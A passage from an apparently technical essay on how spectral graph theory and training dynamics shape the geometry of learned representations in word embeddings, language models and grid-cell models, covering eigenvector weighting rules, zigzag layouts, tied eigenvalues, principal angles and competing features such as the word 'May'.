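- If only the total variance is fixed, all of it goes to the smoothest non-constant eigenvector, and the items lie on a line.
- If the coordinates must be orthogonal and of length one, as in graph drawing, the chosen eigenvectors all have the same weight.
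- If a term −c log fₖ for each eigenvector penalizes flat directions, the best weights are f(λ) = c/λ.
- If the penalty is c fₖ log fₖ instead, the best weights are proportional to exp(−λ/c).

With c = 1, the last two are the rules that gave the hexagon 69% and 86% of the variance on the six-node ring. All four rules are compatible with the decay in energy that Park and colleagues measured in Llama. Park and colleagues also standardized the activations, but this does not rule out a collapse to a line, because every coordinate could be a copy of the same smooth eigenvector. Dividing by the summed squared distance between words, as Lepori and colleagues did, does not rule it out either.

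Park and colleagues also compared the PCs with the eigenvectors using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. For the first and second PCs, it was 0.950 and 0.954 on the grid and 0.942 and 0.930 on the ring, but only 0.745 and 0.755 on the hexagonal lattice. A cosine of 0.745 means about 56% of the first PC's squared length lies along the predicted eigenvector. Cosine similarity ignores size, so even a perfect match would not determine the weights.

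### Weights learned from co-occurrence

For word embeddings, the training process determines how strongly each eigenvector appears. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word2vec loss with an approximation that is accurate for small embeddings. They found that the approximation trains and performs much like the original, and they solved its training dynamics exactly. The approximate problem is to find a table W of word vectors whose inner products WWᵀ are as close as possible to the co-occurrence matrix M*.

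If training starts from very small vectors, each eigenvector of M* with a positive eigenvalue m grows on its own. With a suitable scaling of the loss, its variance s obeys

ds/dt = 2s(m − s)

At first s grows exponentially, at a rate set by m, and then it levels off at m, which gives the finished embedding its square-root scaling.

Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues grow sooner. An eigenvector whose variance starts at s₀ reaches half its final variance after a time of about ln(m/s₀)/(2m). For example, if two eigenvectors have m = 1 and m = 0.5 and both start at 0.0001, the first reaches half its final variance at time 4.6 and the second at 8.5. At time 6 their variances are 0.94 and 0.04, a ratio of about 25, which falls to 2 when training is complete. The weights therefore depend on when training stops, and a plot made early can show a clean circle or line because the other eigenvectors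 have not yet grown.

Whether a model learns eigenvectors one at a time also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified next-token model in which every context has its own freely adjustable vector. With a suitably weighted square loss, gradient descent learns all of this model's singular factors at the same time. Singular factors are the counterparts of eigenvectors for a table whose rows and columns represent different things.

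The square-root scaling depends partly on how training begins. In models with a second table W′ of context vectors, the loss depends only on the product WW′ᵀ. In their 2026 paper on language statistics, Karkada and colleagues point out that multiplying W by any invertible matrix, and W′ by the matching inverse, leaves this product unchanged. The loss would be just as low if W held the eigenvectors at equal size and W′ held all the eigenvalues. The square root arises when W′ starts as a rotated copy of W, because gradient descent then keeps the singular values of the two tables equal.

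For the ring of months, the weights follow from the predicted wave strengths. Variance is strength squared, so the wave with n cycles has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²). Here σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, in units where half the ring has length 1. For σ = 1, which is six months, the first wave has 3.7 times the variance of the second on a ring with very many items, and 3.5 times by the exact formula for twelve months. If σ were one month, the exact ratio would be only 1.5. The first two PCs would still show a circle, but much more of the variance would lie in later PCs.

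The exact formula also connects this theory to the Laplacian. Let q be the factor by which co-occurrence falls with each step along the ring. The formula can then be rewritten so that the variance of a wave with Laplacian eigenvalue λ is proportional to

1/((1 − q)² + qλ)

This weighting decreases with λ, as the spectral account requires, and here that property follows from the statistics of text. When co-occurrence decays slowly, q is close to 1 and the rule approaches 1/λ, a weighting that also arises in some embeddings of trees.

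The measured co-occurrence of the months follows the exponential closely, except on the diagonal of the table, where each month pairs with itself. Karkada and colleagues note that adding a constant to the whole diagonal shifts every eigenvalue equally and leaves their order unchanged. It does change the ratios between eigenvalues, and so the relative weights. They report that their predictions usually miss the absolute size of the waves. They fitted the exponential to M*, whereas the embeddings reproduce a version of M* with its negative eigenvalues made positive. The relative sizes and frequencies of the waves do appear to match.

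### Two dimensions out of a hundred

Cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually minimize, can produce a much steeper weighting. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used it to train a two-layer model that has one vector per node and predicts the next node by applying a softmax to the vectors' inner products. For a cycle and a grid, the model kept only two of its 100 dimensions. Its skew towards the top eigenvectors was stronger than in the eigenvalues themselves, even though it had no regularization.

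The team explains this with the update rule. If V is the table of node vectors, each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of CV to it, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

and P holds the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose that training starts with long, nearly orthogonal vectors. Each node then predicts mostly itself, P is close to the identity, and C is close to a normalized Laplacian with its sign reversed. Every non-constant eigenvector therefore shrinks, and the rough ones shrink fastest. As the vectors become less orthogonal, P changes and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The smoothest eigenvectors reach zero first and stop shrinking, while the others continue to fade. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support this account with experiments and a partial proof, which takes for granted that P + Pᵀ and VVᵀ have approximately the same eigenvectors.

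On the six-node ring, the end state can be worked out by hand. Place the nodes on a regular hexagon with a squared radius of 1.16. The softmax then gives each node a probability of 39% of being followed by itself, 22% for each neighbour, 7% for each node two steps away and 4% for the opposite node. An eigenvector stops changing when P and D⁻¹A have the same eigenvalue on it:

| Eigenvectors of the ring | Eigenvalue of D⁻¹A | Eigenvalue of P | Effect of further training |
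|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Triangle pair | −0.5 | 0.14 | shrinks to zero |
| Alternating vector | −1 | 0.05 | shrinks to zero |

The hexagon also minimizes the loss over all Gram matrices, whatever the width of the model, because the loss is convex in the Gram matrix and the values in the table satisfy the conditions for a global minimum. The same check succeeds on the 15-node cycle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why a wide model converges to so few eigenvectors. For these two rings, the loss and the restriction to one vector per node are enough to explain it, without assuming that gradient descent also prefers simple solutions.

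Longer training adds eigenvectors in the word-embedding model and removes them in the cross-entropy model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that training may still need to stop early in the cross-entropy model, because on some graphs the constant vector grows slowly and all the nodes would eventually collapse towards one point.

### Zigzags

In the hexagon solution, each node's most likely successor is itself, even though the ring has no edge from a node to itself. A vector's inner product with itself is at least as large as its inner product with any other vector of the same length, so a model with one vector per node cannot push this self-prediction below the others.

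More flexible models can correct it by using the negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. On the six-node ring, A has the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2. The constant vector has eigenvalue 2, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 form the hexagon, and the alternating vector, which has opposite signs at neighbouring nodes, has eigenvalue −2. A model with separate input and output vectors can represent a negative eigenvalue by using the eigenvector on the input side and its negative on the output side. It learns a singular value decomposition, in which only the absolute value of an eigenvalue matters. The alternating vector then has singular value 2, while the hexagon pair has singular value 1.

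If the input vectors have these weights, the alternating vector is the first PC. The squared distance is 2.67 between neighbours and between opposite nodes, but only 2 between nodes two steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this layout a zigzag. They see it mainly in models with separate input and output vectors, and in models with additional layers, especially without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). An additional layer can supply the minus sign even when the input and output vectors are the same.

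Adding an edge from every node to itself changes the ranking, because A becomes A + I and its eigenvalues become 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1. The hexagon pair now has singular value 2 and the alternating vector only 1. The squared distances become 1.33 between neighbours, 2 at two steps and 3.33 between opposite nodes, so distance again increases with the number of steps around the ring. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on the 15-node cycle with a three-layer linear network of width 512. The node vectors zigzagged without self-edges and formed a smooth layout with them. They report that self-edges usually remove zigzags.

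The Laplacian alone cannot explain this, because a self-edge adds the same amount to a node's degree and to the diagonal of A, so L = D − A and the Dirichlet energy do not change. Two training sets with the same Laplacian can therefore produce different layouts, with neighbours close together in one and far apart in the other. An analyst who compared only the leading PCs of a network with a zigzag layout to the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the graph, when the smooth eigenvectors may still be present in later PCs.

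Zigzags are less likely when the data link items more than one step apart. On the six-node ring, the table of one-step transition probabilities has eigenvalue 0.5 for the hexagon pair and −1 for the alternating vector. Adding the two-step probabilities, which include returning to the starting node, changes these to 0.75 and 0. A co-occurrence window of 16 words, like the one used for the month embeddings, has a similar smoothing effect.

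The weights also depend on ordinary training settings. In the three-layer network on the 15-node cycle, Noroozizadeh and colleagues varied these settings and measured how the node vectors were spread over the graph's eigenvectors. They also computed a margin that is positive if the node vectors themselves encode the edges.

- With small initial vectors and a learning rate of 0.01, the margin was 7.87 and the leading eigenvectors dominated, although the network used no weight decay or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training).
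- Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 made the weights more even.
- With much larger initial vectors at that low rate, the margin was −0.75 and the vectors spread equally over all the eigenvectors. The network had stored the edges as a lookup table.
- From that starting point, a learning rate of 0.1 produced a more geometric layout. Weight decay did too, and so did dropout with a slightly higher learning rate, but both of these layouts zigzagged.

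The graph was the same each time, so its eigenvectors were too. The table below compares the rules on the six-node ring, leaving out the constant vector.

| Weighting rule | Hexagon pair | Triangle pair | Alternating vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(λ) = 1/λ | 69% | 23% | 9% |
| Exponential co-occurrence, σ = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Cross-entropy, one vector per node | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Singular values of A | 33% | 33% | 33% |
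| Singular values of A with self-edges | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Equal weights (lookup table) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Averaging each item's vector with those of its graph neighbours, which attention can do in graph tracing, gives yet another rule.

### A grid three times as long as it is wide

Even with weights that decrease steadily as λ grows, the first two PCs need not look like the graph. Consider a grid with 12 nodes along its length and 4 across its width. As on the four-by-four grid, its Laplacian eigenvectors are products of waves along the two directions, with eigenvalues that add. A row of n nodes has the eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(πk/n), for k from 0 to n − 1. The smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the grid are:

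| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.068 | first wave along the length |
| 0.268 | second wave along the length |
| 0.586 | third wave along the length |
| 0.586 | first wave across the width |

The first two PCs therefore vary only along the grid's length. All four nodes in a column have the same coordinates, so the 48 nodes occupy 12 points. These points lie on a parabola, because the second wave equals 2x² − 1, where x is the first wave scaled to run between −1 and 1. A network that had learned the whole grid perfectly would look in this plot as if it had learned a bent line.

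The width first appears in the third and fourth PCs. Its first wave has exactly the same eigenvalue as the third wave along the length, because the grid is three times as long as it is wide. PCA can therefore return any rotation of the two patterns, and the width need not have a PC of its own. How much the plot omits depends on the weighting rule. With f(λ) = 1/λ, the first two PCs have 39% and 10% of the variance, and the third and fourth have 4.5% each. With f(λ) = exp(−λ), the shares are 15% and 12%, then 9% each.

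Any rule that decreases with λ gives this order. The width appears in the second PC only if the grid is less than twice as long as it is wide, and at exactly twice it ties with the second wave along the length. Square grids like the ones in graph tracing are therefore a favourable case, because their first two eigenvectors are the two directions. The order changes again with the adjacency matrix, whose eigenvalue is 2.754 for the third wave along the length and 2.560 for the width, so the tie breaks and the width comes later.

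Researchers in manifold learning, which tries to recover a few underlying coordinates from high-dimensional points, call this the problem of repeated eigendirections. When a surface is much longer in one direction, the leading Laplacian eigenvectors are successive waves along that direction, and those after the first add no new coordinate. The usual remedy is to check whether each eigenvector is a function of the earlier ones and skip it if so. Taking the first two eigenvectors, or the first two PCs, omits that check. Karkada and colleagues found a related curve in the geometry they computed for a 31-by-31 grid with exponentially decaying co-occurrence, where cross sections of the surface have the same horseshoe shape as a one-dimensional sequence.

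A linear probe, which predicts a coordinate as a weighted sum of the activations, can find the width if it has enough PCs. On the 4-by-12 grid, a probe on the first two PCs explains none of the variation in width, and one on the first four explains 99.5%. However, a probe cannot measure how strongly each eigenvector appears. In the setting that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the best linear probe's prediction depends on which eigenvectors are available and not on their sizes, because the probe can rescale each one. In noiseless activations, a probe would therefore recover the width equally well whether the width accounted for 4.5% of the variance or a tenth of that.

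## Equal eigenvalues and the freedom to rotate

Several eigenvectors can share one eigenvalue, and the graph then does not determine which of them a network should use. Suppose z and w both have eigenvalue λ. For any numbers a and b,

L(az + bw) = aλz + bλw = λ(az + bw)

so every mixture of z and w is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Such an eigenvalue is degenerate, and the vectors that share it fill a degenerate eigenspace. The graph fixes the space but gives no reason to prefer one set of axes inside it. Computer routines still return particular axes, which depend on rounding and on the order of the nodes.

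### Where ties come from

Most repeated eigenvalues come from symmetry. Moving every label one place around the six-node ring leaves the graph unchanged but turns the cosine wave into a mixture of the cosine and the sine. The mixture must still be an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, which is possible only if the sine has that eigenvalue too. A row of nodes has no such rotation, and its eigenvalues are all different. This is why the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts a single wave at each frequency for historical years but a cosine and a sine for the months.

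On the four-by-four grid, swapping rows with columns exchanges the two smoothest waves, so they have the same eigenvalue, 0.586. The next eigenvalue, 1.172, has only one eigenvector, the product of those two waves.

Joining the grid's left side to its right side and its top to its bottom turns it into a square torus, in which every row and column is a ring. Each direction now contributes a cosine and a sine, so four eigenvectors share the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. On a six-by-six torus that eigenvalue is 1, as on the six-node ring.

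The extreme case is the complete graph, which joins every pair of nodes with equal weight. If every weight is 1 and the values in x add up to zero, then Lx = nx, so all n − 1 non-constant eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, n. The predicted shape is a regular simplex, with all points equally far apart, which is an equilateral triangle for three nodes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For six nodes the simplex is five-dimensional, so a two-dimensional projection keeps only 40% of the variance. One such projection places the nodes around a hexagon in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another, equally valid, places them in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5.

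Networks that learn singular values, like the ones that produce zigzags, have further ties. On the six-node ring, the hexagon pair and the triangle pair share one singular value. Adding the hexagon cosine to the triangle cosine gives (2, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0), which is zero at every odd node. This vector is a singular vector with the same singular value as the smooth wave, although it looks nothing like a ring. The same ties occur on square grids and honeycombs, where nodes also divide into two sets with edges only between them.

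### When the choice of axes changes the picture

A tie is harmless if all the tied eigenvectors have the same weight and the analyst keeps all of them. Two tied eigenvectors z and w together contribute f(λ)(zzᵀ + wwᵀ) to the Gram matrix. Rotating z and w into each other leaves this sum unchanged because the cross terms cancel. The distances between items therefore stay the same, and only the orientation of the plot changes. This is true of the month circle, because its cosine and sine have equal strength.

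Unequal weights change the shape. The theorem that Park and colleagues use to link energy to principal components (PCs) assumes distinct singular values, which means the hexagon on a ring must be stretched along one axis. Suppose a hexagon with sides of length 1 is stretched to twice its length along that axis. If the axis passes through node 0, four edges have length 1.32 and two have length 2. If it passes through the midpoint of an edge, four have length 1.80 and two have length 1. Both shapes have the same singular values and the same energy, 15, so energy minimization does not select either. The theorem still predicts the plane, but its "second" and "third" eigenvectors can be any perpendicular pair in that plane. The version with equal weights makes the sharper prediction that the first two PCs should have nearly equal variance.

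A plot can also mislead by showing only some of the tied directions. On the six-by-six torus, the first two PCs cover only two of the four. If these are the cosine and sine along the rows, the 36 nodes collapse onto a ring of six points. If they are the cosine along the rows and the cosine along the columns, the nodes fall on 16 points of a folded square lattice. Other mixtures give different plots, but all are projections of the same four-dimensional shape.

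A similar problem arises when a plot takes one axis from each of two pairs. For the months, the first two PCs are waves with one cycle per year, and the next two are waves with two cycles. Plotting the first PC against the third can give cos t against cos 2t, which is a parabola, or cos t against sin 2t, which is a figure of eight. Karkada and colleagues show that word embeddings trace such curves, called Lissajous curves, for any two PCs. Their theory predicts the exact curve for historical years, because no two waves have the same eigenvalue, but for the months the curve depends on an arbitrary rotation.

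### Cosines between single axes

Park and colleagues reported cosines between the first PC and the graph's second eigenvector, and between the second PC and the third eigenvector. On their four-by-four grid and ten-node ring, the second and third eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, so each cosine depends both on how well the activations match the predicted plane and on how the axes happen to line up within it. If the planes matched perfectly but the axes differed by 20 degrees, both cosines would be 0.94. At 41 degrees, both would be 0.75.

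The table below lists the measured cosines. The third column gives the rotation that would produce each cosine if the planes matched perfectly. The fourth gives the squared cosine, which is the smallest share of each PC's squared length that can lie in the predicted plane.

| Graph | Cosines (first PC, second PC) | Angle under pure rotation | Minimum share in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 nodes | 0.950, 0.954 | 18°, 17° | 90%, 91% |
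| Ring, 10 nodes | 0.942, 0.930 | 20°, 22° | 89%, 86% |
| Hexagonal lattice, 30 nodes | 0.745, 0.755 | 42°, 41° | 56%, 57% |

For the grid and the ring, the evidence for the spectral account is therefore at least as strong as the cosines suggest. The remaining 10% or so of the first grid PC may lie along the other tied eigenvector, which would be consistent with the account, or outside the plane the two eigenvectors span, which would be evidence against it. The two cosines in each row are nearly equal, as a pure rotation would predict, but two PCs that missed the plane by similar amounts would give the same pattern.

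High cosines in a tied pair also involve some luck. If the planes matched perfectly and the rotation between the axes were random, both cosines would reach 0.95 only about one time in five. A replication with a different random walk could yield cosines of 0.3 on the same grid even if the planes matched just as well.

### Principal angles

Principal angles avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces. The first principal angle between two planes is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those, within each plane. If the columns of a matrix U are the two PCs and the columns of V are the two predicted eigenvectors, all with length one, then the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. Rotating the axes within either plane leaves these values unchanged.

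The single cosines can be the same whether or not the PCs span the predicted plane. If the PCs are the predicted eigenvectors rotated by 41 degrees within their plane, UᵀV has 0.755 twice on its diagonal and 0.656 and −0.656 off it. Both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero. If the off-diagonal entries are zero instead, both principal angles are 41 degrees, and 43% of each PC's squared length lies outside the plane. Park and colleagues' comparison includes only the diagonal, which is the same in both cases. The cosines between the first PC and the third eigenvector and between the second PC and the second eigenvector would distinguish them.

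The average squared cosine of the principal angles between two planes measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. With the constant direction removed, two unrelated planes score 2/(n − 1) on average for n nodes. That is 0.07 for 30 nodes, 0.13 for 16 and 0.22 for 10, so a small ring needs a higher score to be convincing.

The subspaces must begin and end at gaps between eigenvalues. On the four-by-four grid, an analyst can compare two dimensions or three, because the third non-constant eigenvector does not share its eigenvalue with any other. On the torus, the smallest useful comparison has four dimensions. Principal angles do not depend on the weights, so a stretched hexagon scores as well as a regular one. A full test would also compare the variances.

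Yang and colleagues handle the tie correctly in their account of graph tracing. Their convergence theorem concerns a group of eigenvectors and requires a gap in the eigenvalues where the group ends, so on a square grid it applies to the tied pair but not to either eigenvector alone. Before comparing their predicted grid with Llama's activations, they rotated the prediction slightly, which they justify by the equal eigenvalues. Adjusting one angle gives little room to fit a plot of 16 points. Stretching or skewing the grid to fit would have changed the prediction.

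### How noise chooses the axes

Real activations contain noise, which removes exact ties. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, limits how far noise can turn an eigenspace. For PCs, the gaps that matter are those between the weights f(λ). Let E be the noise in the Gram matrix, and let ‖E‖ be its size, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Choose a group of eigenvectors, and let δ be the distance from the group's weights to the nearest weight outside it. One form of the bound is

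sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ

where θ is the largest principal angle between the original eigenspace and the noisy one. In words, an eigenspace turns by no more than roughly the size of the noise divided by the gap.

On the four-by-four grid with f(λ) = 1/λ, the tied pair has weight 1.71 and the next eigenvector has weight 0.85, so δ is about 0.85 for the pair. Noise of size 0.05 can tilt the plane by at most 7 degrees. For either eigenvector of the pair alone, δ is zero, so even very weak noise can turn the axes by any angle inside the plane.

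Word frequency can also set the axes, but only if it breaks the grid's symmetry. Over a very long random walk, the four corner words occur equally often, as do the four inner words, so the tied eigenvalues stay equal. In a shorter prompt, one corner may occur more often than the others by chance, and that imbalance can set the direction of the first PC. Differences between words can have the same effect if the model learned them in training.

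The bound also explains why the month circle survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months. The gap inside a cosine–sine pair is zero, so they measure each gap from one pair to the next. The deletion can therefore rotate the circle within its plane but barely moves the plane.

The hexagonal lattice has the lowest cosines. Rotation could account for them if the lattice's two lowest non-zero eigenvalues were equal, but they are only close. In a 30-node patch of three columns of three hexagons, with the middle column shifted by half a hexagon, they are about 0.170, for a wave along the columns, and 0.203, for a wave across them. The next eigenvalue is about 0.41. The spectral account therefore does predict separate axes here, though weakly.

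With f(λ) = 1/λ, the weights of the first three eigenvectors are about 5.9, 4.9 and 2.4. Let e be the part of the noise that links the first two eigenvectors (z₂ᵀEz₃ in Park and colleagues' numbering). The first two weights differ by 0.96, so if the noise does not change them, the axes turn by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2e/0.96. A turn of 41 degrees requires e = 3.4. This is larger than the gap of 2.5 between the second and third weights, so noise this strong would usually also tilt the plane of the first two eigenvectors. A much smaller disturbance would be enough if it also made the first two weights equal.

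Rotation may therefore account for part of the shortfall on the hexagonal lattice, but probably not all of it. The likelihood of a large rotation also depends on the shape of the patch. A slanted rhombus of nine hexagons also has 30 nodes, but its first two eigenvalues differ by roughly a factor of two, which would make a large rotation less likely.

### Grid cells, where every axis is a neuron

So far, rotation has affected only plots and comparisons, but it matters more when each axis is a separate neuron whose activity an experimenter can record. Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. As an animal moves, a grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, typically fire in only one or a few spots. Several theories derive grid cells from the leading eigenvectors of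 place-cell activity, and in these theories many eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues.

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) simulated an animal wandering in a square box whose opposite sides connected, making it a torus. A single output neuron received input from 625 place cells, and its connections followed a learning rule that performs PCA. The leading eigenvectors came in groups of four or eight, and the first four had equal eigenvalues, as on the torus graph. In separate runs, the output neuron settled on different mixtures of those four, most of them square-like patterns.

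When Dordek and colleagues allowed only non-negative connection strengths, the patterns became hexagonal. Across about 1,500 runs, the average score for hexagonal symmetry rose from 0.30 to 1.07. The hexagons also required inputs with a mean of zero. Place cells with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response did not produce them, but cells with a "Mexican hat" response, in which a ring of inhibition surrounds the central peak, did.

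*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) explains both findings. In its model, a layer of hidden units must reproduce the activity of place cells through a linear readout. Rotating the hidden units and reversing the rotation in the readout leaves the error unchanged, so the error depends only on the space that the units span. If the correlation between two locations depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are plane waves, which are stripes of a fixed width and direction. The eigenvalue depends on the stripes' width but not their direction, so in a large space infinitely many waves have the same eigenvalue.

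The shape of the place cells determines which waves have the largest eigenvalue. With Gaussian cells, these are the slowest waves. A finite square box allows only certain waves, and the slowest ones run parallel to its walls, so their mixtures look like square grids. Sorscher and colleagues note that earlier work using graph Laplacian eigenvectors for navigation also produced square-like grids. With a difference of two Gaussians (a Mexican-hat shape), the waves with the largest eigenvalue have a specific non-zero frequency and point in many directions, and the networks learned irregular mixtures of them.

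A penalty on negative activity determines which combination of the waves forms. Its effect includes a term in the cube of the activity, which is non-zero only for triples of waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Among waves of equal frequency, the three waves in such a triple are at 120 degrees to one another, and their sum is a hexagonal lattice. For example, the cubes of cos x and of cos x + cos y both average zero over the plane, but the cube of the sum of three in-phase cosines of unit amplitude at 120 degrees averages 1.5. Because the waves have exactly equal eigenvalues, even a very weak penalty can decide the pattern.

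In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, the same group (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to track position from velocity alone (path integration). The hidden units developed hexagonal patterns when their activity could not be negative and the target place cells had an inhibitory surround. With the surround but without the constraint on activity, the patterns were irregular.

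Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, objected that the researchers' choices, not the task, produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had any hidden unit with a grid score above the paper's threshold of 0.8. Grids did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of Gaussian place cells, but they did appear with a particular kind of difference-of-Gaussians target, whose width also set the grid spacing. In a dense search of the settings where the theory predicts lattices, one run out of 1,086 scored above that target's range, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

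The objection is mostly about whether the eigenvalues are tied, and less about how the networks resolve the tie. With Gaussian targets, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so there is no ring of faster waves for the non-negativity constraint to select from. Sorscher and colleagues agree that the surround is essential, and they see the failures with Gaussian targets as confirming the theory. The dense search is harder to reconcile with the theory, because grids were rare even where the theory predicts them.

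The argument continued in several more papers. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) repeated that networks trained to path-integrate almost never develop grids unless researchers add them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) found, from recordings of place cells, that two critical assumptions of the theory are probably false.

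Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and consider the need for finely tuned settings a lesser problem, since a brain could use those settings. They consider the place cells a bigger problem, because recorded cells fit Gaussian curves better than differences of Gaussians. They also point out that real grid cells in the same module share one orientation. The eigenvector models instead produce two groups of cells with orientations 30 degrees apart, unless the network also has to path-integrate.

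*Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives the plane waves from path integration, without assuming anything about how place-cell activity is correlated. Non-negativity then restricts the frequencies to a lattice. The hexagonal lattice is optimal because it fits the most frequencies into the narrow band that best encodes position.

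## Other features competing for the same dimensions

In the calculations so far, the graph was the only source of differences between the items. A language model also represents many other properties of a word, such as its part of speech, its ordinary meaning and the number of tokens in its spelling. PCA orders directions by variance alone, so a graph's smooth eigenvectors appear in the leading principal components (PCs) only if they account for more variance across the items than these other properties do.

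A single extra feature can hide the graph on the six-node ring. Suppose f(λ) = 1/λ, the words at the even nodes are foods and the others are not, and the model separates the two groups along an additional direction. If the gap between the groups exceeds about 61% of the hexagon's diameter, the food direction becomes the first PC and the hexagon moves to the second and third. A plot of the first two PCs then shows two columns of points and no ring. If the foods were three consecutive nodes instead, 89% of the food pattern would lie in the hexagon's plane, and the hexagon would look stretched.

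Karkada and colleagues ran into this problem with the 48 contiguous US states. In Gemma 2 2B, the first principal component mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. They left out that component and found that the next ones varied slowly across the map.

The competing features also depend on which activations the analyst collects. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. The first PC followed clock time, with 99% of its variance between hours, and the circle of weekdays appeared in the second and third PCs. Averaging each day's activations over the clock times would remove most of that first component and leave the circle in the leading components. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding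 words shift the representations of all seven days together, without rotating them around the circle. Subtracting the seven days' average representation within each context removes this shift.

### Ranking within a whole vocabulary

A word embedding with w numbers per word keeps only the w leading eigenvectors of M*, so the circle of months appears only if two conditions hold. First, its cosine and sine must be among those w eigenvectors, even though M* also reflects geography, grammar and every other topic. Second, the yearly wave must vary more across the twelve month vectors than anything else those eigenvectors encode about the months.

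A narrow model can make a concept's geometry clearer by dropping weaker patterns. Karkada and colleagues observed that low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography of the US states more faithfully than higher-dimensional ones. However, a concept disappears if its eigenvectors fall below the cutoff.

To see whether a circle survives alongside other features, they analysed a model vocabulary with both seasons and binary attributes, such as singular or plural. Each word has one of N seasons and b attributes, each equal to +1 or −1, and the vocabulary contains every combination. Two words that share attribute r co-occur 1 + sᵣ times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ in it co-occur 1 − sᵣ times as often. Seasons and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so their effects multiply. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and pointwise mutual information,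 which M* approximates, splits into a seasonal part and an attribute part. Apart from the constant vector, its nonzero eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Seasonal wave with k cycles per year | 2ᵇ μₖ |
| Attribute r | 2ᵇ N βᵣ |

Here μₖ is the strength of the k-th wave in the seasonal part, and βᵣ = ½ ln((1 + sᵣ)/(1 − sᵣ)), which is close to sᵣ when sᵣ is small. An attribute's eigenvector does not change with the season, so it is orthogonal to every seasonal wave and does not distort the circle. Projecting the words onto the yearly cosine and sine recovers the circle.

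The circle appears in the leading PCs only if μ₁/N exceeds βᵣ for all but a few attributes, which the theorem does not guarantee. Suppose every word's frequency follows a cosine over the year, varying by 80% above and below its average. Then μ₁/N is about 0.16, and an attribute outranks the yearly wave if words that share it co-occur more than about 16% above the usual rate. If twenty attributes are that strong, a model needs at least 22 dimensions to hold the circle. Real vocabularies also contain many words with little seasonal variation, which lowers the yearly wave's eigenvalue.

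The orthogonality assumes that seasons and attributes act independently and that every combination occurs. If most winter words were also sports words, the seasonal and sports eigenvectors would mix. Attributes with the same value for all twelve months don't distort a plot of the months, because they add the same vector to each month and PCA subtracts the average.

### The word "May"

The joint model gives each word a single season and a single value for every attribute. "May" violates this assumption because one vector represents both the month and the verb, so its embedding lies off the circle.

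An outlier like this can affect the whole plot. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, and May is moved a distance δ at right angles to the circle's plane. The twelve months have a summed squared distance from the mean of 6 along each axis of the circle. The displacement adds 0.92δ² in its own direction, which is more than 6 once δ is greater than about 2.6. Smaller displacements still tilt the components. At δ = 1.5, the first PC leans about 19 degrees out of the circle's plane towards May. Leaving May out of the PCA, as Karkada and colleagues did, is a reasonable correction for a word with a known second meaning, but relies on knowing in advance that the months should form a circle.

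A language model can use context instead. When the prompt was only the name of a month, May stayed out of place in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by the name, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the arrangement of the months became closer to a circle. The graph of the months was the same in both cases, so a spectral prediction based only on that graph cannot account for the difference. The graph would need a separate node for each meaning of "May".

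### A shuffled week

Park and colleagues tested what happens when the graph in a prompt conflicts with an order the model learned in training. They arranged the seven days of the week in a shuffled ring, in which linked days were not neighbours in the calendar. The prompt listed random pairs of linked days. At layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first two PCs still showed the days in calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

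The model's predictions nevertheless came to follow the new ring. They reflected the calendar at the start of the prompt, but accuracy on the calendar order fell quickly at first and then slowly, while accuracy on the new order rose. The two leading PCs therefore showed the order that the model had largely stopped using to make predictions. An analyst who looked only at those PCs would have concluded that the prompt had not changed the geometry.

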